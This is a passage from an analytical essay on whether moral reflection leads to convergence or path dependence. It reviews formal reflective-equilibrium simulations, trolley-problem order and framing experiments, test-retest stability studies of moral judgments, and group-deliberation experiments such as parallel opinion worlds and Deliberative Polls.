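| She should spend her Saturdays volunteering | True | False | Accepts |
| She should pay the £50 she pledged to flood relief | True | True | Accepts |
| She may keep the rest of her income | False | True | Accepts |
| She should keep a promise even if breaking it would do slightly more good | Open | True | Accepts |

The computer gives each combination of commitments and theory three scores. Account measures how well the theory fits the commitments:

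account = 1 − (d/7)².

Here d rises by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each implication on which Nora has no view. Systematicity rewards a theory that settles many sentences with few principles:

systematicity = 1 − ((number of principles − 1)/number of sentences settled)².

Faithfulness measures how much of her starting view Nora has kept:

faithfulness = 1 − (number of starting commitments dropped or reversed/7)².

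The total is a weighted average, and in these examples Beisbart and colleagues gave account a weight of 0.35, systematicity 0.55 and faithfulness 0.10.

The computer first holds Nora's commitments fixed and looks for the theory with the highest total. Duty and Promise contradict each other, so no theory can contain both. One of the best theories has two principles, Promise and the sentence about suffering. It contradicts her commitment to volunteering, which adds 1 to d. It also implies that Promise is true and Duty is false, and she has no view on either yet, which adds 0.6. Account is therefore 1 − (1.6/7)², or 0.9478. Two principles settle all seven sentences, so systematicity is 1 − (1/7)², or 0.9796. Faithfulness is 1 because she hasn't changed any commitments. The total is

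0.35 × 0.9478 + 0.55 × 0.9796 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.9705.

Promise on its own would be a simpler theory, but it would leave her view of suffering unexplained and score only 0.9517.

The computer then holds this theory fixed and looks for the best commitments. Nora accepts Promise, rejects Duty and decides that she need not volunteer, which raises the total to 0.9867. When the computer returns to the theory, it removes the principle about suffering. The theory no longer implies one of her commitments, but the gain in systematicity outweighs this and the total rises to 0.9908. Finally, Nora drops her commitment about suffering, and the total reaches 0.9918. No further change to the theory or the commitments would raise it, so the run ends.

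Nora met no objection to her belief that suffering is equally bad everywhere. She dropped it because it didn't follow from her one remaining principle, and many people would call that a loss. The total measures how well her views fit together and how much of her starting position survives, so a higher total is an improvement only for someone who accepts those two criteria and their weights.

Beisbart and colleagues proved that every run of their model must end, because each change raises the total and there are only finitely many combinations to try. Actual reflection is not guaranteed to end. A comment under the forum post *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"* suggests that a person's conclusions might wander chaotically among several basins of attraction as they revisit old arguments.

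Every run is guaranteed to end, but different runs can end in different places. At the first step, Duty combined with the sentence about keeping promises also scores 0.9705, and the computer chooses between tied theories at random. If it chooses Duty, Nora ends up committed to volunteering and to giving away some of her income, again with a total of 0.9918. The only commitment the two outcomes share is that she should pay the £50.

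This starting point lies on the boundary between two attractors. If Nora had begun by denying that she may keep the rest of her income, the tie would have disappeared and she would have ended with Duty.

### How often simulated thinkers agree

*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) used the same model to test whether reflection produces agreement. Freivogel generated 13,000 random networks of arguments, each connecting seven sentences and their negations, and two random sets of starting commitments for each network. The weights were 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. Freivogel counted only endpoints that had the highest possible total and whose commitments exactly matched the theory's implications. Only 13,621 of the 26,000 starting points led to at least one such endpoint, so the results describe only about half of the starting points.

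Of those 13,621 starting points, 77% led to a single endpoint of this kind. The other 23% led to two or more, even though the thinker's commitments, arguments and weights were the same each time. The runs differed only in random choices between tied options, so this is how much the model's endpoints vary without any perturbation.

Thinkers with different starting points agreed much less often. Among the 2,444 pairs in which each starting point led to exactly one endpoint, only 27% reached the same endpoint. The starting points were random and often far apart, so this is a much harder test than changing the order of two books. Freivogel also found that thinkers who started with similar commitments tended to end with similar ones, and that reflection made their commitments slightly more similar on average.

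Freivogel found that compatibility, a weaker kind of agreement, rose from 7% of the paired positions before reflection to 31% afterwards. Two positions are compatible if someone could accept both without contradiction. Part of the rise probably came from thinkers correcting their own contradictions, because a self-contradictory set of commitments can't be compatible with any other set.

In a second experiment, Freivogel took thirty networks and tried all 2,186 possible sets of starting commitments in each. In a typical network, 870 of these sets led to an endpoint that met the strict standard, but there were only 22 different endpoints. Freivogel presents this as an answer to critics who say reflective equilibrium could justify anything. The result does show that reflection eliminates most combinations of views. But in all thirty networks, every sentence was accepted at one endpoint and rejected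 at another, so someone who doesn't know where to start can't rely on reflection to settle any particular question.

Agreement also depended on the weights. Only 15% of comparable pairs reached the same endpoint when the weights were 0.46 for account, 0.10 for systematicity and 0.44 for faithfulness, compared with 34% when they were 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10. Freivogel attributes much of the convergence to systematicity, since requiring simple theories leaves fewer to choose from. The lower weight on faithfulness may also have contributed, because it let thinkers move further from their starting points. In either case, some of the agreement comes from a standard that the programmer gave to every thinker. Someone who values simple theories for their own sake can welcome this, but a sceptic could call the shared preference for simplicity a directional influence.

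Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the model over a wider range of conditions. They simulated 576,000 set-ups, with between six and nine sentences plus their negations, 36 combinations of weights and four versions of the model (*Introduction*). In 58% of the simulated set-ups, more than one state had the highest possible total (*General Ensemble Properties*), so the thinker's starting commitments and standards did not determine a single best answer.

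Two versions of the model changed only one sentence at a time, which is closer to how people revise their views. Freivogel and Cacean's chapter *Global Optima and Fixed Points* reports that 76% of the original model's distinct endpoints were best states. This fell to 33% in the one-sentence version that kept the original scoring rules, because many runs stopped where no single change would help but a larger one would have. Even the original model reached only 49% of the best states, although the computer followed the branches created by ties. An ensemble can therefore miss many equally good conclusions, so agreement among its runs doesn't show that no other conclusion was as good.

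### Meeting cases one at a time

None of these simulations tests the effect of the order in which a thinker meets arguments. Every sentence and argument is available from the start, and Freivogel notes that ties are the only source of path dependence in the original model. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) presents a different model, in which ten simulated thinkers judge cases one after another. A case is a list of yes-or-no features. Each thinker has a rule made up of a central case and a tolerance, which sets how far other cases may differ from the centre and still fall under the rule. Some cases come with an intuition for or against accepting them. When an intuition conflicts with the rule, the thinker can move the centre, change the tolerance, suppress the intuition or postpone the case.

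Suppose Nora's rule has a central case, a person who is in danger, cheap to help, blameless and far away, and also covers anyone who differs from it in only one feature. She then meets a blameless neighbour who is cheap to help but not in danger, and feels that she should help him. The rule excludes him because he differs in two features. She can include him by changing the central case to someone who is not in danger, or to someone who is nearby. The two changes are equally small. But if she next meets a distant, blameless person who is not in danger and would be expensive to help, only the first new rule covers that person.

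Small choices like this accumulated. When the ten thinkers began with different rules and had little else in common, they usually reached nearly ten different endpoints. They diverged less when they started with the same rule, but more when more cases came with intuitions, because each conflict was another chance to choose differently. Even thinkers who met the cases in the same order could diverge, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter report that different orders increased the divergence. The thinkers came close to full agreement only when they had the same starting rule, order of cases, ranking of features and proportion of cases with intuitions, as well as similar habits for resolving conflicts.

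This is direct evidence that order can matter, but the model's design made an effect of order more likely. Once a thinker has accepted or rejected a case, she never reconsiders it, and every later rule has to respect that decision. Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose this restriction to guarantee that each thinker reaches an equilibrium, but real people can revisit their early judgments. If the model's thinkers could do the same, order might have weaker effects, or some thinkers might never settle.

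In this model, thinkers who usually responded to conflict by changing their tolerance converged more often than those who moved the centre, but some of that agreement was also worthless. When they started with a low tolerance and met a series of cases they felt they should reject, some tightened their rule until it excluded every case, including its own central one.

### From simulated thinkers to people

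A single simulated example can refute a claim about what must happen. These models refute the claim that two thinkers with the same commitments, arguments and standards must agree if both follow the procedure correctly. They can also show which assumptions, such as a strong preference for simple theories, make agreement more common.

The percentages don't transfer to people. They come from random networks of meaningless sentences, and they change with the weights, which nobody has measured in a person. Realistic problems are also much larger. One reconstruction of a philosophical article about runaway trolleys contains 25 sentences, which allow roughly 850 billion sets of commitments. In the *Summary* of their report, Freivogel and Cacean say their results give no solid basis for extrapolating to larger problems. Freivogel expects more sentences to create more ties, and so more endpoints.

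Unlike people, the simulated thinkers never forget an argument or get tired, and those in the original model can compare every possible theory at once. But they can't think of new arguments or talk to each other. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that thinkers who shared their rules and judgments would agree more often, though they did not test this. Freivogel points out that learning of a disagreement might lead people to reopen views that seemed settled.

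The models also can't establish whether differences in a real person's values shrink, persist or grow. To find out, an experimenter would have to perturb someone's reflection and measure the effect at least twice, because a difference of 0.1 in Nora's views at the end of a year could be what remains of a large early difference, or it could have started tiny and still be growing.

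## Experiments on individuals: order, wording and repeated judgment

If reflection brings people closer to their reasons, then the order and wording in which they encountered those reasons should matter less after they reflect. Psychologists have tested this on a small scale, with short moral puzzles and a minute or two of thought. In the most direct experiment, people who reflected reached somewhat different conclusions from people who didn't, but order and wording affected both groups about equally.

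### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

Most of these experiments use versions of the trolley problem. In one, called Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless you divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another, called Push, you can save the five only by pushing a heavy man into the boxcar's path. Many people accept diverting the boxcar, but most reject pushing the man.

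In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave such pairs in varying order to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. People who saw Switch first tended to accept it, and about half of them then rated Push as worse. Those who started with Push condemned it, and then tended to condemn Switch to match. The experiment also included pairs about moral luck (whether a drunk driver who kills someone is more to blame than one who gets home safely) and about harming versus failing to help (snatching a life preserver from a drowning person, or refusing to offer your own). Across all the pairs, order affected the philosophers as much as everyone else.

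The order of the cases affected the philosophers' endorsement of a general principle as well as their verdicts on single cases. At the end of the experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect. The doctrine would justify accepting Switch and rejecting Push. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers who had seen Switch first accepted the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. The gap was wider when the order of the moral luck cases pushed in the same direction. Acceptance was 70% when both orders encouraged people to distinguish the cases and 28% when both encouraged people to treat them alike. Among philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics,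 the corresponding figures were 62% and 29%.

All the philosophers had read the same cases by the time they answered, so this was path dependence in the strict sense. It resembles Nora's year on a smaller scale. A person judges the first case, has to make their judgment of the second fit the first, and then adopts a principle to justify both.

Schwitzgebel calls this rationalization. A commenter on his post objected that finding the principle behind one's judgments is how people ought to do ethics, and reflective equilibrium does recommend something close to that. Schwitzgebel replied that a principle adopted this way might be true. But if the order of two puzzles strongly affects who adopts it, the principle can't be guiding most of those philosophers' judgments.

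### What reflection changed

Three years later, the same two researchers tried to shrink the effect in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015). They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told a random half to consider arguments on both sides of each case, along with other versions of it and other ways to describe it, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. The other half got no such instructions and no delay.

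Everyone then judged Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order. In Drop, you pull a lever that drops a person through a trapdoor into the boxcar's path. The scale ran from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

| Result | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Average rating of Push | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| Average rating of Drop | 4.3 | 4.8 |
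| People who rated Switch and Push the same | 24% | 45% |
| People who rated Switch and Drop the same | 46% | 70% |

Participants rated Switch as slightly good when it came first and slightly bad when it came second, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. The effects on Push and Drop were much smaller, at 0.18 and 0.31. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) had argued that order changes only people's judgments of acts they normally accept, and only when a case they reject comes immediately before. The 2015 figures roughly fit that pattern, though order should not have affected Push and Drop at all.

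The instructions to reflect made people think for longer, raising the median time from 49 to 98 seconds on the first case and from 34 to 66 on the second. They also changed people's answers. In the reflecting group, 39% gave both cases the same rating, compared with 54% of the others. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that reflection narrowed the gap between the two orders, though their experiment was probably large enough to detect even a modest narrowing.

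These people's final judgments failed the perturbation test because they still depended on order. The changes that reflection produced did better, since reflection seems to have made people more likely to distinguish the two cases whichever came first. That change may have been an improvement. It may also have been directional drift caused by the instructions, which told everyone to imagine variants of each case and so perhaps encouraged them to look for differences.

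The same people then chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. Program A will save 200 of them, while Program B has a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving no one. Another version describes the same programs by how many people will die. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when they read about people saved and 79% when they read about people dying, compared with 43% and 83% of the other academics. Reflection made no detectable difference here either, even though the instructions had told people to think about other ways of describing the case.

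The psychologist David Mandel argues that such answers may be reasonable. A reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "600 people will die" to mean at least 600, so the two descriptions would differ in meaning. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that this reading should have the same effect wherever a scenario appears in the sequence. But in their experiment, each person saw a second disaster in the opposite wording, and their second answer shifted towards the one the first wording favoured. They also expected experts to know that the numbers were meant exactly, yet experts showed framing effects just as large. They allow that some other reading might make the answers rational.

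Of the philosophers, 77% already knew the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, 40% said they'd had a stable opinion about them beforehand, and 20% claimed expertise. None of these groups showed smaller order effects than other philosophers. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% gave both cases the same rating in one order and 56% did in the other. The gap was smaller among the remaining philosophers, at 42% and 52%, though this difference between the groups could be due to chance. Asking people whether their views have settled therefore can't replace the reruns.

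The 2015 experiment did not reproduce the effect of order on principles. Among philosophers, 59% accepted the doctrine of double effect after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. Only 66 philosophers had answered under conditions close to the original ones without knowing of the earlier research, too few to show whether the first result was due to chance. The choice of scenario, however, did affect answers about another principle. Of the philosophers who had seen Push, 22% said that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming them at a distance, compared with 32% of those who had seen Drop.

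The evidence that order changes philosophers' judgments is stronger than the evidence that it changes their principles. Later work has confirmed the effect on judgments, according to a Daily Nous guest post, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021). The claim about principles still needs a larger repeat of the first experiment.

A reader of Schwitzgebel's post suggested telling philosophers about order effects and letting them reconsider their answers. Schwitzgebel thought this might reduce the effects, or might increase them by making people more anxious to be consistent. He added that even if the philosophers' answers stopped depending on order, they might have settled on the wrong ones.

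### One counterexample

An early influence can shape where someone ends up only if it lasts long enough to affect what they think next. *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) tested whether one case could have a lasting effect on a principle. Most people agree with the principle, which is that in life-or-death situations one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives." In the case, called Transplant, someone must decide whether to kill one patient and use his organs to save five others, and almost everyone says no.

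In the first experiment, 195 people judged a series of short stories, which included Transplant for only some of them. They then rated their agreement with several statements, including the principle about saving lives, on an unmarked sliding scale. About six hours later, 67 of them returned and rated the principle again. Those who had judged Transplant agreed with the principle less, by 0.79 standard deviations at first and 0.59 after the delay. The study included unrelated stories and statements to hide its purpose, so that people wouldn't adjust their answers to look consistent.

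In the second experiment, with 117 people, some rated the principle only after the delay. Transplant still lowered their ratings. In 67% of random pairings, the person who hadn't seen Transplant would rate the principle higher than the person who had, where 50% would mean no effect. Among people who had also rated it immediately, the delayed figure was 80%. The ratings of the two Transplant groups did not differ reliably, so it is only a guess that recording a changed view may help make it last, as in Gloor's suggestion that a principle grows stronger each time someone's views reach equilibrium.

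The study shows that reading one case can change people's agreement with a principle, and that the change lasts at least an afternoon. That is half of what path dependence requires. But the control group never read Transplant, so the two groups had different information, and a counterexample is a good reason to doubt a principle. Horne and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have agreed with "whatever means necessary" without thinking of killing a patient. For those participants, the change looks like an improvement. To show path dependence, an experimenter would have to give the control group Transplant later and find that the two groups still disagreed.

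### How many judgments depend on presentation

*The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a forum review of this research, concludes that some people's judgments, in some cases, respond to things that shouldn't matter. It adds that how worrying this is depends on how many people and how many cases are affected.

Joanna Demaree-Cotton argued in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2016) that framing changes fairly few moral judgments. She estimated that about 80% of the judgments in the experiments she reviewed would have stayed the same under the other presentation. A later meta-analysis, *Valence Framing Effects on Moral Judgments* (2021) by McDonald and colleagues, pooled 146 experiments that described outcomes either positively or negatively. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, which fell to 0.22 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking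 results.

These averages hide large differences between cases. When 32% of philosophers choose a gamble under one description and 79% choose it under another, at least 47% of the philosophers would have changed their answer if the wording had changed.

The true share could be much higher, because most of these experiments show each person only one version. In the 2015 trolley experiment, 24% of people rated Switch and Push the same in one order and 45% in the other. If all of the 24% would also have done so in the other order, then order made a difference to 21% of people. If nobody would have done so in both orders, it made a difference to 69%. Comparing two groups shows only the net change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that such comparisons alone can't show how large framing effects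 are. They therefore tested four types of framing by giving the same people more than one version, and concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

### The noise floor

Testing the same person twice creates a new problem, because people also change their answers when the experimenter has changed nothing. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) measured how often this happens. They gave 288 people six dilemmas about whether someone should sacrifice one life to save five, and asked them again 6 to 8 days later. Each person saw the dilemmas in the same order both times, with only the characters' names changed.

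On average, people changed their rating the second time in 49% of cases, and those ratings moved by nearly two points on a seven-point scale. In 14% of cases they crossed the midpoint, switching between saying that the person should and should not act. These reversals ranged from 8% for Transplant to 20% for a dilemma about diverting poisonous gas. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.66, where 1 would mean that the first rating perfectly predicted the second and 0 that it didn't help predict it.

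Helzer and colleagues had found the same correlation in 2017, when people gave yes-or-no answers to five dilemmas twice, at least eight days apart. Helzer and colleagues compared each person's average over the five dilemmas, which is usually steadier than a single answer, so the two results match less closely than the equal correlations suggest.

*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren 2020), a master's thesis from the same project, found that judgments about trolley-style dilemmas were about as stable as answers to two standard questionnaires on moral values. These dilemmas are deliberately difficult and far-fetched, and Rehren had predicted that judgments about them would be unusually unstable.

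Some of the changes could have been improvements, if people had thought about the dilemmas during the week and found good reasons to answer differently. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for signs of this when 241 of their participants judged the dilemmas a third time. A change made for good reasons ought to last, but people who had reversed a judgment between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of reversing again. Only 16% of participants said that thinking or discussion had changed their mind about any of the dilemmas, and those people accounted for about 19% of the first reversals. Most of the instability therefore looks like drift, though some of it may not be, since a person torn between two good arguments might keep switching between them.

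A more recent study of choices between kidney patients had similar results. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) asked 404 people, over three to five sessions within about two weeks, which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. An earlier paper, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), had tested fewer than 50 people at a time. Six of the comparisons in the 2025 study appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Two answers from the same person to the same comparison disagree more often than that. Someone who gives her less usual answer 20% of the time, independently on each occasion, will give two different answers 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8).

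Answers were least stable when each patient had several advantages over the other. People who took longer to answer also gave slightly less stable answers, perhaps because they found the comparisons harder.

An experimenter who perturbs someone's reflection has to allow for all this. In an invented example, 100 people judge Switch twice, a week apart, under the same conditions. Seven change from "acceptable" to "unacceptable" and seven change the other way, making 14 reversals. Another 100 people see Switch alone the first time and right after Push the second time. Of these, 20 change to "unacceptable" and four change to "acceptable", making 24 reversals. Without the first group, the experimenter might attribute all 24 to Push. Subtracting the 14 would leave ten, which understates Push's effect, because Push probably also stopped a few people from changing to "acceptable". The clearest measure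 is the net movement towards "unacceptable", which is zero in the first group and 16 in the second.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman could show that order mattered without a repeat test because they compared large random groups. Ordinary inconsistency affects both groups alike, so on average it can't create a difference between them. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to subtract the 14% of reversals from the 20% of judgments that Demaree-Cotton allows may depend on presentation. But an ensemble built around one person, like Nora's two years, needs unperturbed repeats to establish its noise floor.

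The noise floor may also change during a study. The correlation rose to 0.74 between the second and third rounds of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's experiment, perhaps because people were settling their views or remembering their earlier answers.

### A minute of thought and a year of it

The reflecting group in the 2015 experiment spent about a minute and a half on its first case. The experiment can test whether an instruction to think carefully removes order effects, but it hardly tests the kind of reflection Yudkowsky and Gloor had in mind, which involves years of reading and argument.

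People who rate Switch straight after Push do so before the effect of Push has had time to fade, like Nora when a run stops just after her last book. The 2012 question about double effect came later in the questionnaire, but still in the same sitting. Asking the same philosophers again after a month would have shown whether the two groups' answers were converging again.

The dilemmas were also invented, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that people may not take them as seriously as real ones, so some of the instability could be measurement error. A person who rates a case 3 one week and 5 the next might act the same way both times if the case were real.

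Most of these studies also measured judgments about cases, and a judgment can change while the values behind it stay the same. Someone may care as much as before about saving lives but notice a different feature of the boxcar story. Keswani and colleagues came closer to measuring values. They used each person's 60 choices in a session to estimate how much weight that person gave to eight facts about the patients, such as the years of life a transplant would add and how long the patient had been waiting. Some people relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on, while others kept using many but changed the weights considerably from one session to the next.

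The people who narrowed their attention may have been working out what they cared about most, or they may have been tired. Keswani and colleagues say that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, which concerns them because developers train AI systems on such choices. A perturbation such as shortening the sessions could help. People who judged only ten pairs at a time should go on using most of the facts if tiredness caused the narrowing, but should still narrow their attention if they were discovering their priorities.

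## Parallel groups and societies: changing the company

An experimenter can put similar people into separate groups, ask every group the same questions and compare the answers. Each group is then one run, and its members are each other's company as they reflect. The method uses separate groups because one person can't live through the same year twice with different friends.

### Parallel worlds

The method comes from research on pop music. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts invited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. In each of two experiments, some people saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others joined one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded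 each song.

Every song started with no downloads in every world, and people in one world saw nothing of the others. A song's share of downloads still varied more between worlds than between random halves of the people who chose alone, which served as the baseline for chance variation. The songs that were most popular among people choosing alone never did very badly, and the least popular never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. The worlds differed even more when the researchers listed the songs by popularity, which made earlier choices harder to ignore.

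In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (2019), Macy, Deri and colleagues used the same design to study political opinions. They recruited equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and asked them whether they agreed with 20 statements on topics such as robot lawyers, licensed jurors and a ban on cryptocurrencies. They chose topics on which few people had an opinion yet and neither party had a clear position.

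The first experiment divided 2,271 people among ten worlds. In the two control worlds, people answered without knowing what anyone else thought. In the other eight, they could see which party had been more likely to agree with each statement so far in their own world. The statement appeared in blue if Democrats had been more likely to agree, in red if Republicans had, and in purple if the parties were level.

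In the control worlds, the share of Democrats who agreed with a statement differed from the share of Republicans by about 10 percentage points on average, and no single statement clearly divided the parties. In the worlds with influence, the average gap was 21 points among people with a weak attachment to their party and 29 among those with a strong one. These worlds resembled real party politics. In one of them, most Republicans agreed and most Democrats disagreed with the statements about great books, obedience and petrol engines, while the reverse was true of the statements about robot lawyers, licensed jurors and group loyalty.

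But the sides changed from world to world. On 13 of the 20 statements, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. Across all pairs of influence worlds, the party that favoured a statement changed 49% of the time, about as often as chance would produce. One party's majority switched sides in 40% of these comparisons, and both parties' majorities did in 20%. The combinations of opinions were just as arbitrary. People who agreed with a statement about foreign tax policy were more likely to agree with seven other statements in some worlds and less likely to in others.

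The first few people to answer had a large effect. In each world, the party gap among the first ten people to judge a statement predicted the gap among everyone who came later, with a correlation of 0.67. The gap in the control worlds predicted the later gap much less well, with a correlation of 0.18 (the paper elsewhere gives 0.43 for what seems to be the same comparison).

Macy and colleagues report that the party gap on a statement differed by 0.28 on average between two influence worlds, but by only 0.006 between random halves of the control group. Halves of that size should differ by roughly 0.07 by chance, so the 0.006 figure may be an average in which positive and negative differences cancelled out. The influence worlds still differed about four times as much as chance would explain.

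In terms of the earlier equations, these statements started near the boundary between two attractors, and the first few answers pushed them to one side. Whether such an accident lasts depends on what people learn about each other. According to Macy and colleagues, a later reanalysis of the music experiment found that its worlds were slowly moving towards the results of people who chose alone. Each download of an unpopular song raised its count a little, which made the next download more likely, so the effects of early accidents gradually faded. A colour shows only which party is ahead, and once a party has a clear lead, a few dissenters can't change the colour. Macy and colleagues chose this display partly for that reason, and they found no convergence between the first and last thirds of their participants, though they don't rule it out in a longer experiment. They also argue that the display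 is realistic, because people usually know which party supports a policy without knowing by how much.

In a second experiment, 2,310 people did two tasks before giving their opinion. They picked the most plausible explanation for their party's position, and they predicted which party would be more likely to agree in a separate survey, with a chance to win $100. Macy and colleagues expected these tasks to strengthen the influence of earlier answers, but they weakened it, apparently because people paid more attention to the statement itself. The outcomes now correlated more strongly with the results in the control worlds (0.69) than with the answers of the first ten people (0.42). However, participants were thinking about what would suit their party rather than whether a statement was right.

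Nobody in either experiment heard an argument from anyone else. The topics were unfamiliar, and the question began by reminding people of their party. These conditions make it easy for other people to determine someone's opinion. Macy and colleagues accept that strong religious or ideological commitments shape people's views on issues such as reproductive rights. Their results are most relevant to new questions, on which people have little besides others' opinions to guide them.

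### Groups that talk

Discussion within separate groups doesn't necessarily bring the groups closer together, even though people can exchange reasons as well as opinions. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie studied 63 citizens of Colorado. People from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, met in separate groups to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. In an earlier working paper on the experiment, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie add that the members of each group agreed with each other more than before, while the two cities had moved further apart.

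This looks like the sensitive process from the earlier equations, in which each step multiplies the differences between runs. But the groups differed in both company and starting points. To find the effect of company alone, the experimenters would have had to send some Boulder residents to discuss the issues in Colorado Springs.

Random seating solves this problem. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) studied town hall meetings on the US budget that brought together nearly 3,000 people in 19 cities on one day in 2010. The organizers seated people at random at tables of about ten, so some liberals sat with other liberals and some sat mostly with conservatives. Any systematic difference between these two groups of liberals afterwards must have come from the people they sat with.

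The usual way to analyse such an event is to check whether people's opinions moved towards or away from the average opinion of their tablemates. Esterling and colleagues tried this and detected an effect of tablemates on only two of six questions, and neither effect was significant after they corrected for testing several questions. They attribute this to noise in the survey answers, which resembles the week-to-week changes in people's judgments of the trolley problem. Their own method estimates each person's general left-right position and their separate view of each policy, and removes random error from both. With this method, they found that tablemates did change people's views, but they didn't find the move to extremes seen in Colorado. People who thought the discussion at their table was well informed were the most likely to accept policies that went against their earlier leanings.

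The largest body of evidence comes from Deliberative Polls, a method devised by the political scientist James Fishkin. Organizers survey a random sample of the public, send them a briefing with the main arguments on each side, and bring them together, usually for a weekend. Participants talk in small groups with a moderator, question a panel of experts who disagree, and then answer the survey again in private.

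In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues, including Fishkin, examined 21 of these polls, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Most of the polls took place in the United States and Britain. The researchers counted each group once for every issue it discussed, which gave 2,601 cases. They put every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 and checked, for each case, whether the group's members became more alike, whether their average moved towards the nearer extreme, and whether it moved towards the views of members who were male, better educated or richer.

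Members became more alike in about 60% of cases, but only slightly. The standard deviation within a group fell by 0.013 on average, less than it would if two people in a group of twenty each moved 0.1 towards the middle. The group's average moved towards the nearer extreme in only 45% of cases, and towards the views of the more advantaged members in a little less than half. Participants still changed their opinions, with the typical person moving by about 0.2 and the typical group average by about 0.09.

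These results count against the idea that discussion always makes groups more extreme. They don't show that separate groups reached the same conclusions, because Luskin and colleagues measured changes within each group. Suppose two groups both start with an average of 0.6, and one moves to 0.7 while the other moves to 0.5. One has become more extreme and the other less, so the average change is zero, but the groups are now 0.2 apart. To detect this, an experimenter would have to compare the groups directly and test whether the gap between them grows during discussion, since random groups of 15 people would start about 0.09 apart by chance if individual opinions had a standard deviation of 0.3.

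One Deliberative Poll also varied the order of topics. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, describes a weekend in New Haven, Connecticut, in March 2002, when 133 local residents discussed whether to expand the airport and whether towns should share tax revenue from new businesses. The researchers randomly assigned the residents to sixteen groups. Eight groups discussed the airport on Saturday morning and revenue sharing in the afternoon, and the other eight did the reverse. Everyone returned to both topics on Sunday. Participants answered the same questions before the weekend, after the first session and at the end.

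The middle questionnaire let the researchers separate the effect of formal discussion from everything else about the event, such as reading the briefing or chatting over dinner. By then, half the participants had formally discussed only the airport and half only revenue sharing. Formal discussion explained much of the change in views on revenue sharing, but less of the change on the airport. J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary of the study, suggests this was because people had already heard a lot about the airport. This matches the parallel worlds, where company had the most influence on questions that were new to people.

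A test for path dependence would compare the final answers of the two halves, after both had discussed both topics. Farrar and colleagues warn that changes after the first session are hard to interpret, because discussing one topic may have prepared people for the other, and because the Sunday session covered both. The design is also a weak test of order effects, because an argument about flights gives someone little reason to change their mind about property taxes. Nora, by contrast, read Singer and Seneca on the same question. A stronger test would give each group the same arguments about one topic in a different order, and question everyone again a few weeks later.

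### What the procedure changes

The Colorado groups and the Deliberative Polls differed in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show which feature caused the different results. Luskin and colleagues say there is little systematic evidence on each feature's separate effect. But each feature should affect the differences between groups in its own way.

Mixing the members makes the groups more alike before they begin. If an organizer assigns people from Boulder and Colorado Springs to groups at random, every group is likely to contain both liberals and conservatives, who can raise arguments the others haven't considered. Groups made up only of neighbours start further apart and hear different arguments.

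Without a balanced briefing, a group may miss a good argument just because nobody happens to think of it. But a shared briefing also influences every group. Colorado Politics (2026), drawing on a book by Fishkin, describes deliberations after which Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Many of the Republicans had worried that such immigrants paid no taxes and might commit crimes, and the discussions included evidence that they pay significant taxes and have low crime rates. The change looks like an improvement if that evidence is sound. But if whoever prepared it had chosen it selectively, every group would have moved the same way for a bad reason, which would be directional drift.

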